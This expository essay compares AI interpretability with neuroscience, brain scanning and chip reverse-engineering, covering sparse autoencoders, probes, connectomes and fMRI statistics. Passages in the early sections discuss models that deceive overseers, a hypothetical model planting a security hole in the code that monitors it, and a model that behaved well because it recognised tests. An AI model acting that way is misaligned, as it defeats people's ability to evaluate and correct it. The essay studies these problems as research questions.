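# Neuroscience, molecular biology and other instrument-driven sciences as analogies for AI interpretability

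## What interpretability promises and why it is compared with older sciences

Interpretability is research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Neural networks are the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, and many interpretability researchers hope that understanding them will help make AI safe. Their behaviour is hard to explain because nobody writes it directly, as a programmer writes a line for a video game character. Developers choose a general design, the data and a training procedure, and the behaviour develops during training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because people set the conditions but can neither predict nor easily explain the exact structure that results. Biologists and doctors have worked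 on grown things for centuries, which is one reason both enthusiasts and critics of interpretability often draw on the history of those fields.

### A car detector and the tools for studying it

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. In a network that classifies pictures, for example, a picture enters as a list of numbers, each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer's numbers give the answer, such as the probability that the picture shows a car. The units that compute these numbers are called neurons, after the brain cells they loosely resemble. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. They are fixed by training and stay the same for every picture. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes one input, so they change from picture to picture.

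Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went through an image-recognition network, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. In one of its later layers they found a neuron that responds to cars. Its weights connect it to earlier neurons that respond to wheels and to windows, and they favour wheels at the bottom of the neuron's field of view and windows at the top. A toy version, with invented numbers, looks like this:

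car = max(0, wheels below + windows above − wheels above)

The "max" replaces any negative result with zero. A photograph that gives 3 for wheels below, 2 for windows above and 0 for wheels above produces a car activation of 5. An overturned car, which gives 3 for wheels above and 0 for the other two, produces 0, and the weights show why in both cases.

A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name, and here the feature "car" corresponds to a single neuron. Olah and colleagues found that, one layer later, the network spreads "car" over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They call this superposition and think it saves neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n fully independent patterns, but the number of *almost* independent patterns grows exponentially with n. Suppose the layer has one neuron each for spaniels, terriers and poodles,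 and a car registers as the pattern (2, 2, 0). A researcher can no longer tell from the spaniel neuron alone whether the picture shows a spaniel or a car. A faint spaniel beside a faint terrier would also produce (2, 2, 0), so superposition works only if these features seldom occur together.

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. It turns the layer's activations x into a much longer list of entries z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. In the common version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

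‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and λ sets how heavily active entries are penalized. The autoencoder could rebuild (2, 2, 0) from a spaniel entry and a terrier entry at strength 2 each, for a total of 4. A dedicated car entry, with its pattern scaled to length one like the others, can rebuild it alone at a strength of about 2.8. If cars are common enough in the data, training therefore tends to produce a car entry. A person or another AI system then looks at the inputs that activate the entry and names it.

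Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial language model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Rebuilding a model's activations from such features also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 with ones rebuilt from 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

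A probe works in the opposite direction, from a name to a pattern. It is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. To build one for cars, a researcher collects photographs with and without cars, records the network's activations for each, and trains the classifier to tell from the activations alone which photographs contain cars. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that probes are a boring technique that actually works. One known problem is that the probe may learn to detect roads instead if most of the car photographs also contain one. Even a probe that does detect cars does not show that the network uses that information, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses about causes and other methods to confirm them.

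Researchers intervene on a system to learn about causes. Ablation means switching off one part of the system to see what changes. Setting "wheels below" to zero lowers the toy car detector from 5 to 2, and if the network then stops answering "car", the wheels mattered to its answer. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its activations or subtracting it. Adding (2, 2, 0) while the network processes a poodle should push its answer towards "car". Anthropic steered a language model by amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

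### Certifying a model and learning from it

Researchers want two things from these tools. One is deployment assurance, meaning evidence strong enough to justify releasing a particular AI system. Amodei's long-run aim, for example, is a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and that would become a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models. The reason to look inside a model is that a sufficiently capable deceptive one could give its examiners the answers they hope for, whereas faking its internal processes seems much harder.

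Nanda once accepted that argument but no longer does. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) objects that it holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Superposition and tool errors already make it hard to draw confident conclusions, even about a model that hides nothing. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception may also have missed one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule it out. In the discussion under that piece, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the small pieces of a model they set out to explain.

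Nanda tentatively takes "high reliability" to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either internal or behavioural methods will reach that level for systems far smarter than people. This forecast covers only human research, and Nanda declines to guess what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. Nanda still wants interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

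The other hope is to use interpretability as an instrument of alignment science, which is research into why AI systems acquire the goals and habits they have, and how to change them. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind described a typical problem, in which a model introduces a security hole into the code that monitors it and investigators must determine whether it was scheming or confused. The two answers call for very different responses, and investigators need evidence about only one incident. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Anthropic has sketched a related routine in which its researchers audit a model several times during training, look for the approximate cause of any warning sign, rewind the last stage of training as far as necessary and try again. If their diagnosis is wrong, they have to make another attempt,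 and the next audit may reveal the mistake.

A case from 2025 shows that even partial understanding of a model can be useful. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a pattern of activations associated with being tested, which they had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. This steering raised the rate to roughly 8%. The researchers had only a very incomplete picture of what went on inside the model, but they were still able to fix the measurement. The 8% figure remains uncertain, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, and it is hard to rule out that some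 of the new behaviour was a side effect of the steering.

All this happened during a pre-release audit, which shows that the two hopes can overlap in a single piece of work. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 likewise describes experiments with interpretability methods as "practical tools" within a larger assessment that also included behavioural tests, and Anthropic did not base the release on the interpretability methods alone.

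The history of another science bears on each hope differently. For assurance, what matters is whether people in that field learned to vouch for an individual patient, organism or program, and how long it took them. General knowledge is not enough, because a doctor who understands how tumours grow still has to establish whether this patient has one. Time matters because an explanation that arrives forty years after a model's release can't help anyone decide whether to release it. For alignment science, the useful evidence comes from the period when researchers had an instrument but only a partial explanation. If the instrument helped them choose better experiments or drop a bad treatment, a long wait for full control would matter much less, though it would still matter. Nanda's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and puts particular value on results within two to five.

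### Who draws the comparisons, and what they can prove

The best-known comparisons were made to argue for a position. Olah and colleagues used the microscope to argue for close study of single neurons and weights, and to reassure researchers who worried that descriptive work looked unscientific. They wrote that microscopes seem to have languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Amodei used the phrase "MRI for AI" to win support for the field. He described a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again, and said he would bet on a working MRI for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), used weather, biology and psychology to argue that research should start from large-scale patterns and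 that the neuron-by-neuron approach deserves less money. They also used the MRI comparison to support their case, since an MRI machine shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought through its neurons.

Some of these arguments rest on a mechanism and others on a base rate, and the two need different checks. People who argue from mechanism identify a property of what the older science studied, explain how it helped or hindered research, and claim that neural networks share it. For example, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that meteorologists do not trace single molecules because the atmosphere consists of countless parts with weak, nonlinear connections, and that AI models are built similarly. One good case can be enough to support such an argument, provided that networks have the property and that it has the same effect in them. Olah and colleagues also rely on a mechanism.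 Cell biology is fruitful because cells are similar across species, and they ask whether different networks also form similar features. They described their own evidence for this as anecdotal.

A base rate is a frequency, such as the share of sciences that gained a powerful new instrument and turned it into practical control within ten years, or the share that needed a century. Estimating it doesn't require knowing the mechanism, but the result depends on which sciences are counted. *Zoom In* opens with the microscope and cells, X-ray crystallography and DNA, and atomic theory. These are all successes, so they cannot show how often a new way of looking fails. A small sample would also leave the rate uncertain. If three sciences out of nine had reached control within a decade, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 70%, assuming the nine were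 drawn at random. The AI Frontiers essay also argues from a track record, but it uses the record of interpretability itself, which it considers poor.

### A yardstick for nine histories

Nine older efforts have histories detailed enough to use: the mapping of whole nervous systems, brain scanning, the Human Brain Project, brain-computer interfaces, psychiatry, the microscope and the medicine that grew out of it, recombinant DNA, drug design from protein structures, and the reverse engineering of software. Four facts about each make them comparable: the date of the instrument or discovery, the date of an accepted explanation, the date of reliable control, and whatever delayed that control.

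The first date is usually easy to find, but the second needs some care, because an explanation can persuade its discoverers long before the evidence justifies it. Olah and colleagues tested their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves by building a replacement with hand-set weights, which behaved much like the original. They were just as definite that another neuron in the network, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, was not responding to anything cats and cars have in common. In 2026 their co-author Nick Cammarata argued in a post that the neuron instead tracks a V shape common to both. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner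 workings of leading models. It is therefore safer to count an explanation as accepted when specialists outside the original team agree with it than when it is first confidently published.

Control means the ability to change a system's behaviour reliably and as intended, without serious side effects. The bridge-obsessed version of Claude does not meet this definition. Anthropic changed the model's behaviour in the direction it chose, but the change also affected conversations that had nothing to do with bridges. A striking laboratory demonstration is therefore not enough to set the third date. The third date also need not come after the second, since people can learn to control something they cannot yet explain.

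The fourth fact determines how much of a history carries over to AI. If a treatment came late because surgeons could not safely open a living patient's skull, the delay is little guide to interpretability, since researchers can open a network whenever they like. But if it came late because doctors had no agreed way to tell whether a patient was improving, interpretability could face a similar delay. Developers have the same problem with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

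## Mapping and recording whole nervous systems

Neuroscientists tried to trace every connection in a nervous system long before anyone tried it in an artificial network, and they came close with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections, after following each cell through a long series of electron microscope images. The worm suits this work because every animal has the same neurons, with much the same connections. But in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) pointed out a major gap among the neurons of the cord along the worm's belly. Earlier researchers had filled it by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

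### What the worm's wiring diagram left out

Electron microscope images show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, so researchers can count the synapses between two neurons. The count is only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects the other, and it doesn't show whether the sender excites or inhibits the receiver. The worm's neuron AFD, for example, has the molecular equipment to inhibit its partner AIY but excites it, because AFD also releases small signalling molecules called neuropeptides. Neuropeptides can leave a neuron far from any synapse, drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a matching receptor, and wiring diagrams don't show these connections.

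Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the missing effects directly. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried one protein that activates the cell under purple light and another whose glow tracks calcium, which shows when the cell is active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and filmed which others responded. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, passed their strict test for a reliable response. A neuron often responded to one stimulation and not to the next, and for some pairs the sign of the response changed between trials.

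To find out what anatomy alone would have predicted, the team simulated the same experiment on a computer. They took the strength of each connection from the synapse counts and its sign from the genes active in each neuron, and added common assumptions about timing. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to have stronger measured ones, but the overall fit was poor. The team scored it with R², which in its usual form is

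R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The predictions from anatomy scored below 0.

To find the cause, the researchers fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without adding any connection absent from the diagram. The fit improved but remained poor, so they suspected that the diagram lacked some connections. They repeated the stimulation in 18 mutant worms with a defect in the release of neuropeptides and some related chemicals. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections in the diagram, yet in ordinary worms it set off strong responses in three types of neuron that it does not touch. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to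 communicate only in this wireless way, and they consider that number a minimum.

Wireless signals explain only part of the mismatch, because anatomy predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better but still poorly. Some of it may also come from the simulation's assumptions. The engineered worms also crawled at no more than a fifth of normal speed, so their nervous systems may not work quite as usual. But a large share of the neuron pairs with a direct wired connection showed no measurable effect of one neuron on the other, a discrepancy that does not depend on the simulation. The measured responses were also better than anatomy at predicting which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm.

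This atlas appeared 37 years after the wiring diagram, and specialists still have no accepted account of how the whole network produces the worm's behaviour.

### A fly simulation that made good predictions

Much larger connectomes followed once software could do most of the tracing. A map of the adult fruit fly's central brain, published in 2024, has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched films.

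The worm atlas might suggest that such maps are of little use for prediction, but Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, got a great deal out of the fly's. They turned the map into a simulation much cruder than the ones Europe's Human Brain Project set out to build. Two equations describe each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

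dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the remaining effect of recent inputs. T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly v and g fade, respectively. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to rest. With these constants, a single incoming signal needs about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so firing usually takes several inputs in quick succession. The 0.275 was the only number the team was free to adjust.

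They first activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

In their largest test, they predicted whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would make a living fly lift its proboscis, and then activated each type with light. They predicted movement for 11 types and saw it in 10 of them. They predicted no movement for the other 95, but four produced it. They were therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, though guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92. Experiments confirmed 91% of all 164 predictions that the team could test, or 84% when these 106 are excluded.

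Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to an attraction to mild salt. In the simulation these neurons inhibited MN9, and the model correctly predicted that in living flies they would suppress the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that the cell would respond strongly only to the group with 103, although the wiring diagram alone suggests that both groups would activate it. Recordings confirmed the prediction. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons counteract the other group, which probably explains the difference, but the team has not yet tested this in flies.

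The model did worst with inhibitory neurons and with one type that appears to rely on neuropeptides. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model also leaves out neuropeptides.

The fly's 91% and the worm's negative R² are compatible because the two teams set very different tests. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two short pathways whose inputs and outputs were already known from earlier experiments. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron in the head affects each of the others. Researchers also come fairly close to controlling the fly's feeding, since they can usually make it lift its proboscis using a type of neuron chosen from the model. This took very little time once the map existed, but it relied on years of work on the same circuit, and the researchers did not search for side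 effects.

Missing data on the strengths and signs of connections, and on chemical signals, account for much of the long delay in explaining the worm's nervous system. Interpretability doesn't face these gaps, because researchers can read every weight of an artificial network and its neurons affect each other only through those weights. If missing data were the only obstacle, a complete record of a network should be enough to explain it.

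### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that idea on the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour, as if the chip were an animal. They had the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. Engineers understand the chip completely, so they could tell whether any explanation of it was right.

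*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) was inspired by Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, a critique of molecular biology. Lazebnik imagined biologists shooting metal particles at a large supply of identical radios and noting which damaged part went with which fault. He held that people understand a radio when they can repair a broken one.

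Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience in turn. All of them found structure in the data, and some of it was real:

| Method | What Jonas and Kording found with it | How the chip actually works |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that stores information in step with the chip's clock | The groups reflect real circuits, but physically there is only one type of transistor |
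| Tuning curves, which relate a unit's activity to something outside it | A few transistors with activity closely tied to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples they showed is directly involved in setting that brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs that look almost independent, in a group that is clearly coordinated | Brains show the same pattern, yet the chip's interactions are very simple |
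| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | An influence of the registers (small number stores) on the accumulator, where results collect, but none in return during *Pitfall* | The influence runs both ways |
| Dimensionality reduction, which condenses the activity of all the transistors into a few signals | Signals that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

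They also tried ablation, which neuroscientists call lesioning. They disabled each transistor in turn by jamming it "on" and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others stopped two and 186 stopped exactly one. A neuroscientist who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

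No transistor is specific to one game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and any program may use that circuit. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only *Donkey Kong* carries a digit when adding two numbers during start-up. A transistor in the carry circuit would then look specific to *Donkey Kong* until somebody tried a fourth game that needed the same carry. The lesion did cause the failure, but the label depends more on which three games the researchers chose than on what the transistor does.

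A correct explanation connects several levels. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is an addition, the arithmetic unit adds two stored numbers with a row of one-bit adders. Each adder receives two binary digits, a and b, and a carry c from the column before, and computes:

sum = a XOR b XOR c

carry out = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Adding 1 and 1 with no incoming carry therefore gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which is two in binary. A handful of logic gates perform these operations, each made of a few transistors. Someone who knows all this can work out which programs will fail when a particular transistor breaks, even programs nobody has run yet, whereas the list of 186 transistors can't be used to predict failures in a new game.

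Jonas and Kording objected to the belief that more data, analysed in the usual ways, would eventually produce understanding. They did not dismiss connectomes, since they needed the chip's wiring to build their simulator. They also thought that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instruction the processor was carrying out at the time. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

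### Whether a chip is a fair test

In the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist replies that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain, because the same methods have given real, if partial, insight into brains. Researchers have found neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston. They can erase particular memories in animals and predict from brain activity where an animal is about to go, and surgeons can evoke vivid experiences with tiny currents. Nothing comparable was found in the chip. The essay attributes the difference to how each system came about. Engineers build computers in separate layers so that a game designer never has to think about transistors, so the activity of one transistor has little to do with the game. Brains change gradually and as a whole, which seems to tie their parts more closely to the outside world. Training also changes an artificial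 network gradually, and interpretability researchers do find parts of networks that they can name.

The essay presents this as a guess, but it is a reasonable one, and the car detector in InceptionV1 fits it well. The guess gives researchers some grounds to trust tuning curves and probes more in a neural network than in a chip. Lesions are harder to defend. *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, cites evidence from machine learning that an intervention can wrongly tie a function to one part of a network. Researchers have also changed a network's output in a specific way by editing weights outside the part that localisation methods had picked out. Scale is another problem, because in the worst case the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as a researcher may have to silence them in every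 combination. Even the worm's 302 neurons have about 10⁹¹ combinations. Real circuits may need far fewer experiments than the worst case, but nobody can assume so in advance.

A fairer test would use a system that resembles a brain but that researchers can still inspect fully. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using trained artificial networks. A researcher would apply a standard tool to a network, use the result to form a hypothesis about how the network performs its task, and then test what the hypothesis predicts for a new intervention. The researcher would have some reason to trust the tool if the network behaved as predicted, and otherwise would have only a plausible story.

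Nobody knows beforehand how a trained network works, which Lindsay considers an advantage over the chip. Researchers who already know the answer may credit a tool with a finding that came from their own knowledge, and they may design tools that find only the kinds of mechanism they expect. When an explanation of a brain recording is inadequate, researchers can also blame an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state, but they don't have these excuses with an artificial network because everything in it is recorded.

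Some common practices in neuroscience have already done badly in such tests. For decades researchers paid special attention to neurons that respond selectively to one thing. Lindsay cites studies of artificial networks in which this selectivity mattered far less to performance than expected, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. In another study, the results of a popular method for comparing two networks' activity patterns depended partly on features unrelated to what the networks do. Analyzing how their activity changes over time gave more consistent results.

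Methods now also move from AI interpretability to neuroscience. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a tool, related to the sparse autoencoder, that they and their colleagues built for recordings from living brains. They used it to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for how much it stands out. They leave open whether such components are the real ones, and write that a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive" despite a decade of major advances in recording.

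### Prediction without explanation

Many neuroscientists have meanwhile turned to predicting brain activity, a goal they can measure more easily. They train a large network on brain recordings and check how well it predicts activity it has not seen. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford trained on recordings from mice watching action films. The twin can predict how the neurons will respond to new images. Meta's *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 volunteers. It predicts responses to new stimuli and also works for people whose scans were not in its training data.

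According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that AI models of the brain will keep improving as the data grow, as language models did. Stanford also plans to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the twin is feasible or would be useful. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body too.

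The best argument for optimism is that these models can learn from several animals at once and apply what they learn to another. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* takes this as a sign that neural activity has something like an alphabet and a grammar that different brains share. If so, the grammar may be easier to find in a model that has learned it than in a living brain, but somebody would still have to extract it. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick: "You can't explain one black box with another black box."

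*Trading places* uses L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, to illustrate the gap between prediction and explanation. The drug relieves symptoms by raising dopamine levels in the brain, but it can also cause headaches, so a program could use patients' headaches to predict whose symptoms will improve. If doctors then give the patients painkillers, the headaches disappear while the improvement continues, and the program's predictions fail, though predictions based on dopamine would still hold. On this view, a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds after an intervention, and researchers have to intervene on a system's parts as well as record them to find one.

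By that standard, Shiu and colleagues' crude fly model is closer to an explanation than a far more accurate model that has only matched recordings, because they tested theirs by switching neurons on and off in living flies. Interpretability research that relies on probes alone has the same weakness as a model that has only matched recordings. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) suggests narrowing the gap between prediction and explanation by disturbing and modifying AI models as researchers would a laboratory animal. Nobody built today's AI models to explain the brain, but researchers can learn more from these experiments than from prediction scores.

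Practical benefits have come more slowly. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a 2014 book of forecasts, from around the start of neuroscience's "big data" era. Since then, neuroscientists have gained better atlases, instruments and models, but most of their analysis methods have changed little. Mineault adds that turning discoveries into treatments is still hard.

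## Brain scanning and the problem of false findings

Researchers can't engineer glowing neurons into human volunteers, so they often study healthy human brains with functional MRI (fMRI), a method that grew out of a 1990 discovery. An ordinary MRI scan uses magnets and radio waves to show anatomy. A functional scan also tracks oxygen in the brain's blood by taking a new picture of the whole brain every two or three seconds. When neurons in a region become more active, extra blood flow usually brings more oxygen than they need. The share of haemoglobin without oxygen therefore falls, and because that form weakens the signal, the region looks slightly brighter.

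This measurement is indirect and coarse. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, often about 27 cubic millimetres in volume. A voxel of that size would hold more than five million cells at the density of the mouse cortex that the MICrONS team mapped. Human cortex is less dense, but the scanner still returns a single number for the huge population of neurons in each voxel. That number is also only loosely linked to the neurons' activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) reported in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that the signal can even move in the opposite direction to oxygen use.

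### How a dead salmon produced a brain map

Suppose a volunteer looks at photographs for ten seconds, rests for twelve, and repeats this many times. For each voxel, a researcher works out the curve that the signal should follow if the voxel responds to the photographs, and fits this equation:

signal = baseline + β × expected curve + noise

The researcher divides the estimate of β by its standard error to get a score for the voxel, then colours every voxel whose score exceeds a threshold. The bright patches in a published brain image therefore show which voxels passed a statistical test. A common threshold is one that an unresponsive voxel would exceed by chance once in 1,000 tests.

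A full brain image has about 130,000 voxels. If none of them responded to the photographs, about 130 (130,000 × 0.001) would still pass. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999^130,000, which is almost exactly 1.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, the salmon was already dead when they got it from a fish market, and they scanned it an hour later. The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, so they could expect about eight false alarms. They got 16, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Twice the expected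 number is not very surprising, because the software had blended each voxel with its neighbours to reduce noise, which made false alarms occur in clumps.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, each of the salmon's voxels would have to pass a threshold of 0.05 / 8,064, or about one in 160,000. That is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels carry largely the same signal, and it hides real responses. Bennett's team used two less strict corrections. One accounts for the smoothness of the image, and the other limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported. No voxel in the salmon was significant under either correction, even when the team raised the tolerated error rate from 5% to 25%.

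Every major fMRI software package already offered such corrections. But in a later full paper with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 143 of 490 studies published in five journals in 2008 lacked them. They suspected that investigators left them out because they did not want to risk losing their results.

### Seventy teams and fifty thousand brains

Correcting the threshold leaves many other analysis choices open. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Tom Schonberg and colleagues measured how much those choices matter in a study published in *Nature* in 2020. Stanford News' *Complex data workflows contribute to reproducibility crisis in science, Stanford scientists say* (2020) describes how they gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making simulated gambles, and the same nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond. The teams chose their own software, cleaning steps and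 thresholds, and even drew the borders of brain regions differently. Vox's *how one experiment can lead to 70 different conclusions* reports that more than 84% of the teams accepted one hypothesis and almost 95% rejected three others. The teams were divided on the remaining five.

The yes-or-no answers exaggerate the disagreement. If one team's score for a region falls just above its threshold and another's falls just below, they give opposite answers although their evidence is nearly the same. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites a later comparison in which the teams' full maps were much more consistent than their answers suggested. It recommends that researchers print results below the threshold in fainter colours instead of blanking them out.

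Another remedy is to combine the analyses. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, did this with the maps of 55 of the teams. Because all the maps come from the same scans, they can't count as 55 separate pieces of evidence. One of the proposed methods computes, for each voxel,

combined score = average score / √(average correlation between the analyses)

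where the average includes each analysis's correlation of 1 with itself. Suppose every team finds a score of 2. Treated as independent, the 55 results would combine to a score of nearly 15, but if each pair of analyses has a correlation of 0.5, the combined score is only 2.8. The method assumes that all the analyses are sound, so it offers no protection against a mistake that most teams share.

Comparing people is harder, for instance to find out whether those with a certain trait have different brains. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined links between brain measures and psychological ones in data from about 50,000 people. In the main analysis of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in new data was 0.16,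 which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people.

A typical brain-scanning study has about 25 participants. In a sample that small, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.4 or 0.5 in either direction, so a weak link can pass a significance test only if chance has inflated it. A stricter threshold selects results that chance has inflated even more. Correcting for multiple comparisons, which fixes the salmon problem, therefore makes a published link from a small study less likely to replicate. In studies with fewer than 500 participants, only about 5% of significant links replicated. Marek and colleagues calculate that a study with a strict correction needs about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting one of the strongest 1% of links. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, so scanning each person for an hour would cost about $9.5 million.

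Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from many brain regions can give replicable results with fewer participants. Marek and colleagues also found such models more robust, though harder to interpret. None of this undermines studies that compare two tasks within the same person, where the effects are larger.

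Interpretability researchers can cheaply run a network on a million inputs, so they rarely have to work with only 25 observations. But they would have too few observations if they wanted to know which internal differences make some leading models more honest than others, because there are only a few leading models.

### Reverse inference

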